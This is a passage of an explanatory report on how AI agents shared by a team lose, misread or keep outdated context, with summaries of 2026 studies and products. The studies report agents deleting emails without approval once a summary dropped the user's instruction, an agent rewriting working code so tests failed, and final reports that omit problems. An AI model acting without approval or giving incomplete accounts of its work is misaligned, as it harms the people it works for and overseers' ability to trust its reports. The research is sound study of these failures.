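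Some instructions may be ones that no person agreed to. Zarzycki found that 36.4% of instruction sets had a later edit marked as AI-assisted, though such marks don't show which words the agent wrote. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenHands, another coding agent, instructs its model to save lasting facts in AGENTS.md. The agent has then presented information that its human colleagues haven't accepted. Google's Gemini CLI instead puts some of what it learns in an inbox as proposed changes for the user to review.

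### How a team could get acceptance

A team can test whether a rule works by asking the agent to apply it to a case. In a new session, the support manager might write, "It is the morning of the 5th and an email to all customers is in the queue. What do you do first?" If the agent says it would send the email, the rule hasn't worked. The agent's answer is better evidence than an accurate repetition of the rule, just as a relevant reply in conversation is better evidence of understanding than a nod. For stronger evidence, the manager could queue a harmless email to one colleague and see whether the agent asks about the date, since the agent may not act as it predicted.

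A human colleague who has accepted a rule usually remembers it the next week, but an agent starts each session with no record of having passed the test. Even Opus 5 complied fully with a simple rule in only about three-quarters of sessions. The team therefore needs fresh evidence that the agent is following a rule whenever a mistake would be serious. For example, the launch file could require every report of a customer email to state who confirmed the date and when, and the product lead could see at once whether the statement was true.

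The team can use software to enforce the rules that prevent the most serious mistakes. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. The engineer could similarly block any email to all customers until the product lead had confirmed its dates. This works only for rules that software can test. Voria and colleagues could write acceptable checking programs for fewer than half of the security and management instructions they tried.

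Getting acceptance from people requires less new technology. A team can review changes to its context file as it does code, and ask everyone affected by a new rule to approve it. In the launch team, the lawyer would have had to approve the line "The lawyer approves wording, not timing", and would have had good reason to ask who was approving the timing. The team that Lindley and colleagues followed sometimes gathered around one agent session and agreed on the answers, which gave each person evidence of what the others had understood. Approval can become a formality, especially if the file grows by 57 words every day or two, so the team should also delete rules that no longer matter.

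## What goes wrong when an agent acts on missing or outdated team context?

A context file that the whole launch team approved in March may be wrong by May. Stale context is information that was right when somebody recorded it but is no longer right when an agent acts on it. It is one of four ways a team's news can fail to reach an agent's work. All four can lead to the same wrong email, but fixing one often doesn't help with the others.

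### Four causes of one wrong email

| Cause | How it could happen in the launch team | What a colleague would see |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the fact down | The three people at the meeting agree on the 17th and go back to work without making notes | The agent gives the 10th, and a search of the folder turns up nothing newer |
| Somebody wrote it down, but the agent didn't retrieve it | The engineer saves the notes, and the agent never opens them | The agent gives the 10th, then finds the 17th as soon as somebody tells it to look |
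| The software dropped it when it shortened a long session | The product lead mentions the 17th to the agent in the morning, and the summary that replaces the conversation leaves it out | The agent uses the 17th before lunch and the 10th after it |
| The agent retrieved it after it had ceased to be true | A planning file still gives the 10th, and the agent reads it just before sending | The agent gives the 10th and names the file as its source |

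The second and fourth causes combined in the original case. The agent didn't open the notes with the new date, and it relied on a request whose date had been right when the support manager made it.

Customers would read the same email in all four versions, so the team has to question the agent or read its log to find the cause. People tend to respond to this kind of mistake by writing more down, which fixes the first cause but does little about the second and third. It makes the fourth more likely, because somebody has to update every extra copy of a date.

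*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) divides the path from a stored fact to an agent's action into more steps and adds a failure at the end, where the agent has the right information in its context window but doesn't use it. This failure also occurred in several of the experiments below.

### Three teams that drifted

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied coordination continuity, their term for how far teams keep a workable basis for acting together as their work changes. Their November 2026 paper draws on three settings.

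| Setting | People and dates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific team working with biological data from several sites | Four participants, March to June 2026 | Two group and four individual interviews, five observed working sessions, selected chats with Copilot |
| A machine learning research team | Seven researchers and managers, February to June 2026 | A workshop, seven interviews, a follow-up survey |
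| The Assembly, the researchers' own shared repository | The researchers themselves, March to October 2026 | Written reflections, meeting transcripts, the repository's full history |

The scientific team mostly lost information that it never wrote down. In sessions it called "question loops", one of the agent's questions drew three different answers, which revealed existing disagreements. But the software was designed for a single user, so one person typed while the others commented aloud, and many of their side decisions never reached the agent. Colleagues who later received the agent's code often weren't told why it worked that way.

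In the machine learning team, people's understanding of the work diverged from one another's as well as from their agents'. The team planned by the quarter and in two-week sprints, with weekly meetings in between. Members said they would believe they shared an objective but have slightly different ideas of its priorities or of what would count as success. Often nobody noticed these differences until the next meeting. The team seldom recorded the reasons for its decisions, so anyone who missed a meeting had to reconstruct them in conversation. Agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow, and nothing compared that output with what the team had meant to do.

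The Assembly had the opposite problem, since its members recorded nearly everything. The agents consulted the unchanged goals before the 186 meeting transcripts, so they relied on an outdated record and did not retrieve the newer reasoning in the same repository. The researchers also found it hard to tell what an agent had in its context at any moment.

Lindley and colleagues describe this pattern as "build, act, drift, rebuild". People and agents build enough shared understanding to take the next step, then act on it. Their understandings drift apart as the work changes, and they have to rebuild a shared one before going on. The launch team built its shared understanding on the day of the request and acted on it when the agent queued the email. Their understandings drifted apart on the 3rd, and the team never rebuilt a shared one. Some drift is harmless, but it matters when people's expectations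 of the next action no longer fit together.

Rebuilding all the time would leave no time for the work, so the paper singles out "consequential moments", when somebody is about to act on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. The morning of the 5th was one such moment. The agent had no sign that the date was in doubt, but it could have recognised that an email to every customer is hard to take back. This is another reason to tie checks to the kind of action.

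This framework came from the cases, so they do not test it, and eleven participants besides the researchers are too few to show how much harm drift does. Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity may have influenced their account of the Assembly. They also used AI to help identify themes in both team studies. In two of the three settings, people had set out to build agents into their work, so they may have had more records to maintain than an ordinary office.

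### A simple model of staleness

A small calculation shows why old records become a problem sooner than people expect. It is purely illustrative. Suppose that facts about a project last 30 days on average and lapse at a constant rate, whatever their age. The chance that a fact still holds *t* days after somebody recorded it is then

*P* = e^(−*t*/30).

After 14 days, the chance that a fact still holds is about 0.63. But an agent seldom relies on just one fact. The launch email depended on the date, the price, the list of customers, the approved wording and the product's name. If five such facts go out of date independently, the chance that all of them still hold after 14 days is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 0.10. The team would have to confirm a single fact about every three days to be 90% sure of it, and all five about every 15 hours to be 90% sure of them all.

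Real facts change at uneven rates. A product's name may last for years, while a launch date is most likely to move in the final weeks, when people test everything. Facts also tend to become outdated together. If all five depended on one decision, they would either all stay current or all become outdated, and the chance would stay at 0.63.

Studies of software projects give some idea of how long wrong records survive. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools never changed after they were first saved. They also found that an instruction file in OpenAI's Codex project contained, for 24 days, an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Treude and Baltes ran an automatic checker on 356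 repositories and found outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of them.

### Agents that follow an outdated record

Xu and Wu tested what coding agents do when their instructions are outdated. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, the file told agents to report messages with a print command, although the code had moved to a logging system. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project, and they followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

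Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned it. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions so that text on a malicious web page can't control them. An agent could likewise read the launch team's notes, report that they give the date as the 17th, and still send the email with the date in its instructions.

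Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file to give existing code precedence over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But in these projects, the file was always the outdated source. If a team had just written down a new convention and not yet changed its code, agents that followed the same sentence would keep the old convention.

Stale instructions in real projects can be harder to spot because the work still gets done. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from active projects. They had two Claude models fix 22 bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved, and agents used the old folder in 78 of the 80 runs with that line. They never used an outdated file location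 in the 84 runs where the task didn't depend on it.

The old command ran no tests, but the computer reported success because of how the agents had combined it with another command. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, its first check of its fix therefore tested nothing. The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug. The outdated line added about two tool calls per run for Sonnet, and the researchers detected no clear difference in the other cases. Across the 133 runs in which agents used an outdated path, only 21 final reports mentioned the problem, and no agent corrected the file. A colleague would have seen a fixed bug and a successful report, and the next agent would have encountered the same outdated line.

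Those agents could recover because the missing folder eventually produced an obvious failure. A customer's inbox accepts an email with any date in it.

Facts often become outdated without anything in the record openly contradicting them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which later news undermines an earlier memory without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work says months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers buried both remarks in long chat histories. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall across three kinds of question.

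| What the question did | Correct when the news concerned the same fact | Correct when it concerned a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the old belief still held | 92% | 69% |
| Took the old belief for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Asked for help that depended on the new situation | 71% | 55% |

Newer models may do better, but knowing this pattern can help people phrase requests. If the support manager writes "Remind customers that we launch on the 10th", the request assumes the outdated launch date, and every unaided model did badly on questions of that kind. The right-hand column resembles the situation in the hours before the meeting on the 3rd, when an agent that learned of the payment fault would have had to work out for itself that the launch date was in doubt.

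### Rules that vanish from a long session

Compaction replaces a long session with a summary, which can leave out instructions the agent still needs. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in 100 sessions. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions, and the summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of these. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in its context.

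In wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. That figure probably overstates the danger for current agents, because most of the summarising models were small and open, and many of the instructions sat at the start of long conversations stitched together from unrelated pieces. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

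Salle and colleagues think summaries lose rules because the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules. An agent can also work out what it was building from its own files, but an instruction like "don't touch the customer list" may exist only in the conversation. On one benchmark they tested, the first summary lost an average of about one of three rules against cheating, and the tenth had lost about two, because each summary built on the one before. Results varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 losing about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex losing nearly all three.

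In Salle's study, task scores barely changed for the two models with the largest context windows, however early the software compacted their sessions. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that compaction did much more harm. It took sessions in which agents had succeeded, compacted them partway through and had models finish the job. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 68.5%. The two studies used different tasks, and the agents in Salle's could consult files they had saved. In either case, a manager who checked only whether the work was finished could miss that an agent had lost a rule.

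### One wrong entry, many readers

Shared memory can also spread a wrong fact before anyone corrects it. In August 2026 the Chinese company Tencent released a test version of Team Memory, which lets a team's agents share one memory store. According to AAP's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days*, Team Memory turns past conversations, project documents, code and successfully completed work into four kinds of reusable memory. New entries are private until somebody shares them, and each has an owner, a version and a status.

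Kerner (2026) reports in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that the project's documentation described no process for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents had already read and reused, and didn't explain what happens when two agents' memories disagree. Suppose one agent stores the 10th as the launch date, the support manager's agent uses it in a help page, and the lawyer's agent puts it in a contract. Correcting the stored date later leaves both documents wrong, and the entry's version number doesn't show who copied from it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, "stale propagation", in which one agent updates a customer's address and another keeps using the old one. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that systems still offer few guarantees that a deletion will reach everyone who shares a memory.

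An agent can also mistake copies of a claim for independent confirmation. If three agents repeat the 10th because they all read it in the same place, a fourth may count three sources. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents share a store of invented facts, then asked a model questions that it had to answer from the store alone. When the store held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the model repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of tests. A high figure was likely because the model had nothing else to consult, but an agent that trusts its team's memory is in much the same position.

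They also compared rules for which claims to accept into the store. Requiring two independent sources kept out most false claims but an even larger share of true ones. The best rule accepted only recent, uncontradicted claims labelled as coming from an authoritative source. With this rule, the model gave false answers in 6% to 9% of tests, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that still let it answer most questions. The rule failed in every scenario that had no authoritative source, and it could not detect false claims wrongly labelled as authoritative. The launch team could adopt a version of it by accepting a launch date only from the product lead, provided that the software, not the agent writing the entry, records who gave the date.

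### Which repairs work?

Dates on stored facts help if the agent can see them. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real facts that change, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions, because old and new versions match the question equally well. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 93% of the time. But when two models answered from the search results without seeing the dates, sorting lowered one model's accuracy from 56% to 33% and raised the other's only from 61% to 68%. The models still received both versions and couldn't tell which was newer. With the year shown beside each fact, both models answered about 95% of questions correctly.

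The date on a stored fact should also show when somebody last confirmed it, and the record should name that person. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested small models on booking a room when an official calendar gave Room B and a stored note gave Room A. The largest of these models ignored a plain outdated note every time, but followed it every time in the hardest version of the test, where the note looked newer than the calendar. An office could cause the same problem by accident. If somebody corrected a spelling mistake in the old planning file on the 4th, the file would look newer than the notes from the 3rd.

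There is less evidence for expiry dates. The nearest test is Murshed's search that gave older facts less weight, which ranked the current fact first 78% of the time, worse than sorting by date. An expiry date also can't detect a change. If somebody had confirmed the 10th on the 2nd, it would still have counted as current on the 3rd under a three-day limit, and the price might have expired although it was still right. Expiry works better as a prompt to check a fact again than as a reason to delete it.

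Marking a fact as superseded resolves the contradiction between old and new versions. When Murshed's system replaced the old version with the new, one model's accuracy rose to 98% even without dates. Systems in use do this less reliably. Graphiti correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its standard search ignored the marks, so it put the current fact first only 35% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use the marks, the figure was 83%. The software also has to recognise that two statements concern the same fact, which is difficult when one note uses "launch date" and the next "go-live". Deletion can also remove too much. One method, run with a small model, sometimes erased facts unrelated to the new information. Keeping the old version with a clear mark lets people undo such errors and see what they once believed.

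Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides, when new information arrives, which older memories to keep, retire or mark as unknown. It raised an old model's score on their benchmark from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gains were in recognising outdated beliefs when asked about them and in rejecting requests that assumed those beliefs were still true. The prototype got fewer than half of the requests right when they merely depended on the new situation.

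To keep compaction from dropping a user's standing instructions, Wang and colleagues had a separate program collect them and attach them to every summary. More than 90% of the instructions survived. Instructions on such a list can also become outdated, so somebody has to remove those that do.

Checking again just before a high-stakes action is the only one of these repairs that can catch all four causes, though none of these experiments tested it directly. In the illustrative model, five facts confirmed an hour ago have about a 0.99 probability of all still being true. The agent has to check with whoever can change the fact. If the launch agent had checked the planning file on the morning of the 5th, it would have found the old date, the 10th, again and sent the email with more confidence. The product lead would have told it the new date, the 17th, even if nobody had written it down.

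## What changes when one agent serves many team members?

If the launch agent asks the product lead on the morning of the 5th to confirm the date, it gets the right date, and the lead knows the agent has it. The support manager doesn't know this and may spend the morning rewriting the email by hand. Unlike an agent with one user, an agent with four has several people to stay aligned with. It can share a fact with some of them and not others, and they can give it conflicting instructions.

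### Why common ground doesn't add up

A team of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2^*n* − *n* − 1 groups of two or more. Four people and an agent therefore form 26 groups, including 10 pairs, and each group may share different things. Ten people and an agent form 2,036 groups.

After the meeting on the 3rd, the new date was common ground in only four of the launch team's 26 groups: the three attendees together and each pair of them. Suppose the product lead then tells the support manager by phone and the agent in a private chat. All five members now know the date, but it is common ground in only two more groups, the lead with the support manager and the lead with the agent. The support manager has no reason to think that the agent knows, and the engineer has no reason to think that either of them does.

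Even ten separate conversations, one for each pair, would create less common ground than one meeting. The lawyer would know that the engineer and the support manager had each heard the date, but not that they had discussed it with each other. Often this doesn't matter, because a team rarely needs every group to share a fact. For the launch email, it would have been enough for the product lead, the support manager and the agent to share it as a group.

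### What a message in a channel makes common

In *Using Language*, Clark distinguishes several roles among the people who can hear a remark. The addressee is the person the speaker is talking to. Side participants belong to the conversation, but the speaker isn't addressing them at that moment. Overhearers can hear the conversation but have no part in it. Speakers try to make sure that side participants can follow, but have no such duty to overhearers.

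A channel, like a shared folder, shows who could read a message but not who has read it. Suppose the product lead mentions the agent in the team's channel and writes that the launch is now on the 17th. The engineer replies "Good, that gives me a week", so the lead knows the engineer has seen it. The support manager also reads the message but doesn't respond, so the lead can't tell whether the manager has seen it.

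The agent's role depends on how the software passes messages to it, so it can change from one message to the next.

| Where somebody posts the new date | The agent's role | What the sender can assume |
|---|---|---|
| In a message that names the agent | Addressee | It has received the text, and a relevant reply will show how it interpreted it |
| In a thread where the agent is already working | Side participant | It has probably received the text, if the software passes on replies |
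| Elsewhere in a channel that the agent monitors | Overhearer | It may have read the text without connecting it to the email |
| In a channel that the agent doesn't read | None | Nothing, unless the agent searches for it |

Some agents also choose whether to join in. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to follow a group chat and decide when to respond or stay quiet. That spares people unnecessary messages, but they can't tell from its silence whether it has understood.

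People also choose their words for whoever they are addressing, which makes a message harder for anyone else to interpret, including an agent that retrieves it weeks later to answer another person's question.

### Testing an agent's memory of group conversations

In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested how well memory systems handle conversations among several people. They generated about 120,000 workplace messages in four fields: technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. For each message, software chose the author, recipients and thread, and GPT-5 then wrote the text to suit the author's role, tone and expertise. To make the conversations less tidy, they had about a quarter of replies challenge an earlier point, added typing errors and factual mistakes, and had some teams reverse earlier decisions.

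Each question in the benchmark comes from a particular member of the group, because the right answer can depend on who asks. For example, "token" can mean a piece of text to one engineer and a login credential to another. In the launch team, the engineer who asks "When is the release?" might mean the software, while the support manager might mean the public announcement.

The researchers compared memory systems, which extract and organise facts as messages arrive, with simpler tools that search the original messages. One of those tools was BM25, a keyword search method that gives more weight to rare words.

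| What the question tests | Best score of any system | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting facts from distant messages | 42.3% | 40.1% |
| Finding the latest version of a decision, or what it replaced | 27.1% | 25.2% |
| Understanding a term that different people use differently | 37.7% | 14.2% |
| Working out whom "I" or "my" refers to | 46.9% | 40.8% |
| Reasoning about dates and the order of events | 54.9% | 54.9% |
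| Recognising that the conversation doesn't contain the answer | 82.6% | 78.0% |
| Average for the best single system | 46.0% | 43.2% |

Keyword search beat four of the five memory systems on average, but it did badly on ambiguous terms. Yang, Lai and colleagues think the memory systems lost information when they turned conversations into self-contained facts. These systems were designed for one user. They tend to use a person's identity only to decide where to store a fact and may overwrite one person's view with another's. One system, Mem0, kept outdated statements alongside their replacements and scored under 5% on updated decisions.

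In most cases, the systems' main problem was finding the right message. They failed to find it for 41% to 79% of the questions that had an answer, depending on the system. Even when they found the message, their accuracy on ambiguous terms was below 40% in nearly every test.

The researchers kept a question only if a basic search-based system failed to answer it, and made easier questions harder until it failed, so these scores don't measure how often an agent would answer a team's ordinary questions wrongly. This selection probably disadvantaged keyword search too, which makes its second place more impressive. GPT-5 wrote the conversations, judged how realistic they were and marked the answers. The memory systems processed the messages with an old, small model, GPT-4o mini, so a newer model might preserve more of what people said.

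Still, the comparison gives a team good reason to keep original messages alongside any extracted facts. "Launch is on the 17th" is more useful with a link to the thread, which shows that the product lead set the date in reply to the engineer's news.

### How several people become one "user"

Even an agent with the right messages may have trouble telling who wrote each one. The usual chat format has one role each for the developer's instructions, the user and the model, so it has no separate roles for a product lead and a support manager. When several people write to an agent, the software usually adds their names and combines their messages into a single user's text.

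In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identify the same assumption in how models are trained. Most training examples contain one person's request and a suitable reply, and preference training usually reduces people's judgements to one overall score. The model has no built-in way to represent that different replies would suit the support manager and the product lead.

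Names written as ordinary text are also easy to imitate. If the support manager pastes in a line beginning "Product lead:", the model has to attribute it to the support manager. Software can reduce this risk by attaching the sender's verified account to each message, but the model still has to interpret that label correctly. The researchers labelled speakers in three ways: writing that a person "says" something, putting a colon after the name, and using tags. They also describe a format with a separate role for each person, but the interfaces they tested didn't support it.

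### When people's instructions conflict

Economists call somebody on whose behalf an agent acts a principal. With several principals, an agent needs some way to choose between them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues express this choice as finding the action *a* that gives the highest total for

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*),

without breaking certain rules. *U*₁(*a*) is how well the action serves the first person, given their authority and private information, and *w*₁ is the priority that somebody has assigned to that person. One rule prevents the agent from following a lower-ranking person's request at the expense of a conflicting one from somebody higher. Another prevents it from revealing private information to people without permission.

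The weights may not matter for the launch email. The support manager wants customers to hear on the 5th, and the product lead wants them to have the right date, so an email sent on the 5th that gives the date as the 17th would satisfy both. The weights matter if the product lead wants to postpone all customer messages while the support manager insists on sending one.

The researchers' benchmark, Muses-Bench, tests simpler cases in which the correct priorities and permissions follow from stated rules.

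| Scenario | What the model has to do | How the researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Decide which requests to accept, then carry them out | Whether it chose the right requests, and whether its output met limits such as "under 100 words" |
| Access control | Answer an HR director's question about salaries but refuse an engineer's, even if the engineer falsely claims permission | One score for protecting information and another for helping authorised people |
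| Arranging a meeting | Collect everyone's availability and find a time that works | Whether the time suits every required person, without invented availability |

Access control needs two scores because a model could protect every secret by refusing to answer anybody. The score for choosing requests likewise penalises both accepting invalid requests and refusing valid ones. It is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the number the model accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If four requests are valid and the model accepts three of them plus one invalid request, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

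Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models and found that the models had some ability to serve several people without special training. But the models followed instructions much less well when users' requests conflicted, and often failed to apply priorities consistently. They also revealed more private information as conversations went on. When arranging meetings, they were slow to notice whose availability was missing, and they needed extra rounds of messages or settled on a time too early.

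An older model simulated the users in the access control and meeting scenarios. The benchmark also gives each person a single authority level from 1 to 10, but authority in the launch team depends on the subject. The product lead sets the date, and the support manager is responsible for customer messages. An agent that always obeyed the higher-ranked of the two would defer to the wrong person on one of those subjects. The line in the team's context file about who decides what would be more useful to the agent than a ranking.

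Conflicting instructions can also mean that someone has missed some news. If the support manager asks for an email giving the date as the 10th, and the product lead has already said the 17th, the support manager probably hasn't heard about the 17th and doesn't disagree with it. The agent should follow the lead and tell the support manager why. Otherwise the email will be right, but the support manager will be preparing staff for the wrong day. If the agent explains this in a thread they both follow, each can also see that the other has the date.

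### One agent for a whole channel

Most work with Anthropic's Claude Tag is visible to the whole channel. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, anyone in a channel can give Claude a task, and anyone can redirect that task by replying in its thread. The details below describe the beta as of July 2026.

Everyone in the channel shares "one Claude", but each thread has its own session, and sessions don't directly share what they are working on. If the product lead mentions the 17th in a thread about prices, the session writing the customer email in another thread doesn't automatically receive that date, though it can still find it in the channel's history or in memory.

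Even in a single thread, people and the agent may have different information.

| Event | What people can see | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|
| The product lead corrects a message from "the 10th" to "the 17th" by editing it | The 17th | The 10th, if it had already received the message |
| Somebody first mentions Claude at the end of a thread of 80 messages | All 80 messages | Up to 50, starting with the oldest |
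| An administrator connects a new tool | The new tool in the settings | The tools it had when the thread began |
| The agent finishes a step on its checklist | The change, if they open the thread; Slack sends no notification | A record of the finished step |

The problem in the first row is especially easy to miss, because after the edit everyone who opens the thread sees the correct date and could reasonably assume that the agent has it too. Anthropic advises people to post a correction as a new reply. The 50-message limit causes a similar problem, because a team's latest decision usually comes near the end of a long discussion. The product lead should therefore repeat the date when bringing the agent in.

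Because Claude's tools are fixed when a thread starts, it may have different tools in two threads in the same channel. If an administrator connects the team's calendar at noon, Claude never gets access to it in a thread that began that morning, but does in a new one. A colleague who concludes from the old thread that "Claude can't see the calendar" will be wrong about the new one.

Claude saves what it learns in public channels to a shared memory that it can use throughout the company's Slack workspace, so somebody in the sales channel can benefit from a decision made in the launch channel. In a private channel, Claude can read this shared memory but saves what it learns there separately. Anybody in a channel can ask Claude what it remembers about that channel, and can correct or remove entries. Administrators can also view, edit and delete memories, according to Anthropic's *What is Claude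 Tag?*.

In June, Anthropic announced that memories would stay within the channels that administrators define. For example, a Claude for sales wouldn't pass memories to one for engineering. A team that read only the announcement might expect two public channels to have separate memories, but according to the later documentation, that separation requires a private channel.

An optional "ambient" mode lets Claude follow up on quiet threads and point out relevant information without being asked. This has the same benefits and drawbacks as any volunteered message, but an agent that reads many channels has more information to share and can send it to more people who might not need it.

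### One agent with many private conversations

SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, keeps people's work with a shared agent more separate. *Team Bots* (2026), the product's September launch announcement, describes agents that everyone on a team can use. Each person's conversations with the agent are private, and the agent keeps a separate memory for each person. The agent's owner can't read colleagues' chats either, according to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*. But any file, app or password that the owner or a manager adds to the agent becomes available in everyone's chat.

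If the product lead tells a Team Bot in private that the launch has moved, the support manager may still get the old date from the same Bot an hour later. According to SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots*, updated in November, a Bot can learn things for the whole team, but the owner or a manager must approve what it learns from colleagues. This gives them a chance to catch mistakes before they spread, but it also delays correct news. A manager who is away may not approve the new date before an email goes out with the old one.

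The contrast with Claude Tag is only partial. People can also message Claude privately, and a team can invite a Team Bot into a Slack channel, where everyone sees its replies. By November, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) was promoting Bots that learn from everyone they work with.

SpaceXSI also limits how many people an agent can act for at once. According to SpaceXSI's *Message and collaborate*, when a Team Bot in a Slack thread passes work to other Bots, it acts for the person who mentioned it. A personal Bot can't pass on work from such a thread because the thread belongs to several people. These rules make it clear who requested each piece of work, but they don't determine which request should take priority if the support manager and the product lead mention the Bot one after the other.

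OpenAI's ChatGPT Space centres on shared documents that people and AI can both edit and comment on (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*). OpenAI first offered it to Pro, Business and Enterprise users in September. By November it was also available to users on the cheaper Plus plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*).

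| What people mainly share | What the launch team would gain | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A channel, as with Claude Tag | One visible correction can inform the agent and several colleagues | The lawyer can't ask an awkward question without an audience, and anyone can redirect somebody else's task |
| An agent's skills and files, as with Team Bots in private chats | People can ask freely, and their personal preferences stay separate | Two people can get different dates without noticing |
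| Documents, as with ChatGPT Space | Everyone can work from the same current draft | The draft may not contain the reasons behind a change or show who has read it |

A shared channel is the best of these for the launch date, because several people need the date and nobody needs it kept secret. A private chat is better for the lawyer's first questions about whether the payment fault could lead to legal claims. A team can use both, as long as somebody posts a decision in the shared channel once it affects other people's work.

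### A shared agent in more than 20 teams

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues at Google studied an agent that combined group and private conversations. The agent joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. It had its own account, like a colleague, and could take part in chats, documents and software projects. It answered questions and scheduled meetings, and could also act without being asked, for example by reporting a software fault that people had mentioned in a chat.

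The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams. They found that the agent had difficulty with the unwritten habits colleagues rely on, which disrupted people's work. Users also had no established idea of what kind of colleague the agent was, so each worked out separately how to treat it. Teammates who share an agent can therefore have different mental models of it. People wanted the agent to earn its independence gradually instead of using all its abilities from the first day.

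The participants were a small group at one company, and the agent's developers co-wrote the study. However, a separate group of researchers at the company chose the participants and analysed the interviews. The developers saw only the final findings and anonymous quotations.

The agent's privacy controls affected common ground in different ways. In group chats, the software did not use information from people's private conversations with the agent. This protects people, but colleagues in the group can't tell what somebody has discussed with the agent privately. People could also add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or fault report to stop the agent from reading it. Everyone who sees the tag knows that the agent doesn't have that information. If the launch team had marked its meeting notes #NoAgent, the product lead would have had little reason to assume that the agent had read them.

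### Shared context and confidentiality

An agent that serves several people may know more than any one of them. This helps it coordinate their work, but one person's information can also affect what the agent gives someone else.

Sometimes an agent applies one person's instruction to another person's work, even though nobody is trying to obtain a secret. Suppose the lawyer tells the agent to leave dates out of drafts, meaning contracts. The agent stores the instruction without recording who gave it or what it applied to. Two days later, it leaves the launch date out of a customer email it drafts for the support manager. The GroupMemBench results make this kind of mistake plausible, because several memory systems failed to connect facts with the people they came from. Separate memories for each person would prevent it. In a shared memory, each entry should record who gave an instruction and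 whose work it covers.

Private information can also reach a group when people misunderstand an agent's settings. According to SpaceXSI, a personal Grok Bot in a group chat may use what its owner told it privately, unless the owner has asked it to keep something out. Everyone in the group can read its replies. An owner who thinks of the private chat as separate may not realise they need to ask.

A model can't repeat something that never enters its context window, so a team can protect secrets more reliably by restricting which files and memories an agent can load in each channel than by instructing it to be discreet. In Muses-Bench's access control scenario, the model has the salary information and must decide whom to tell, so one bad decision can reveal it. Separate memories remove the need for that decision. Everyone in a Claude Tag channel works with the same access, so anyone added to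 the channel can ask the agent about anything it can reach there.

Separation can also hide information that the team needs. Suppose the engineer privately tells the agent about plans to leave the company on the 12th, and the product lead then asks the agent whether the payment system will be ready for the 17th. If the agent can't use the private conversation, it may say yes and unknowingly mislead the lead. If it can, even a vague warning may reveal that something is wrong with the engineer's plans. The agent would do better to say that it can't confirm the date and suggest asking the engineer, which is a reasonable answer whether or not it knows a secret. It could also privately ask the engineer for permission to tell the lead, so that the engineer decides when the news becomes common ground.

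## Who knows what when an agent is part of the team's memory?

An agent can send the product lead to the engineer with a question about payments only if it has some record that the engineer is the person to ask. Human colleagues keep many such records in their heads, an arrangement the psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory. Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel introduced the idea in 1985 in work on couples, and Wegner's *Transactive Memory* (1987) applied it to groups. On this view, a group's memory consists of what each member remembers plus the communication that lets the others use it.

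### A memory spread over several people

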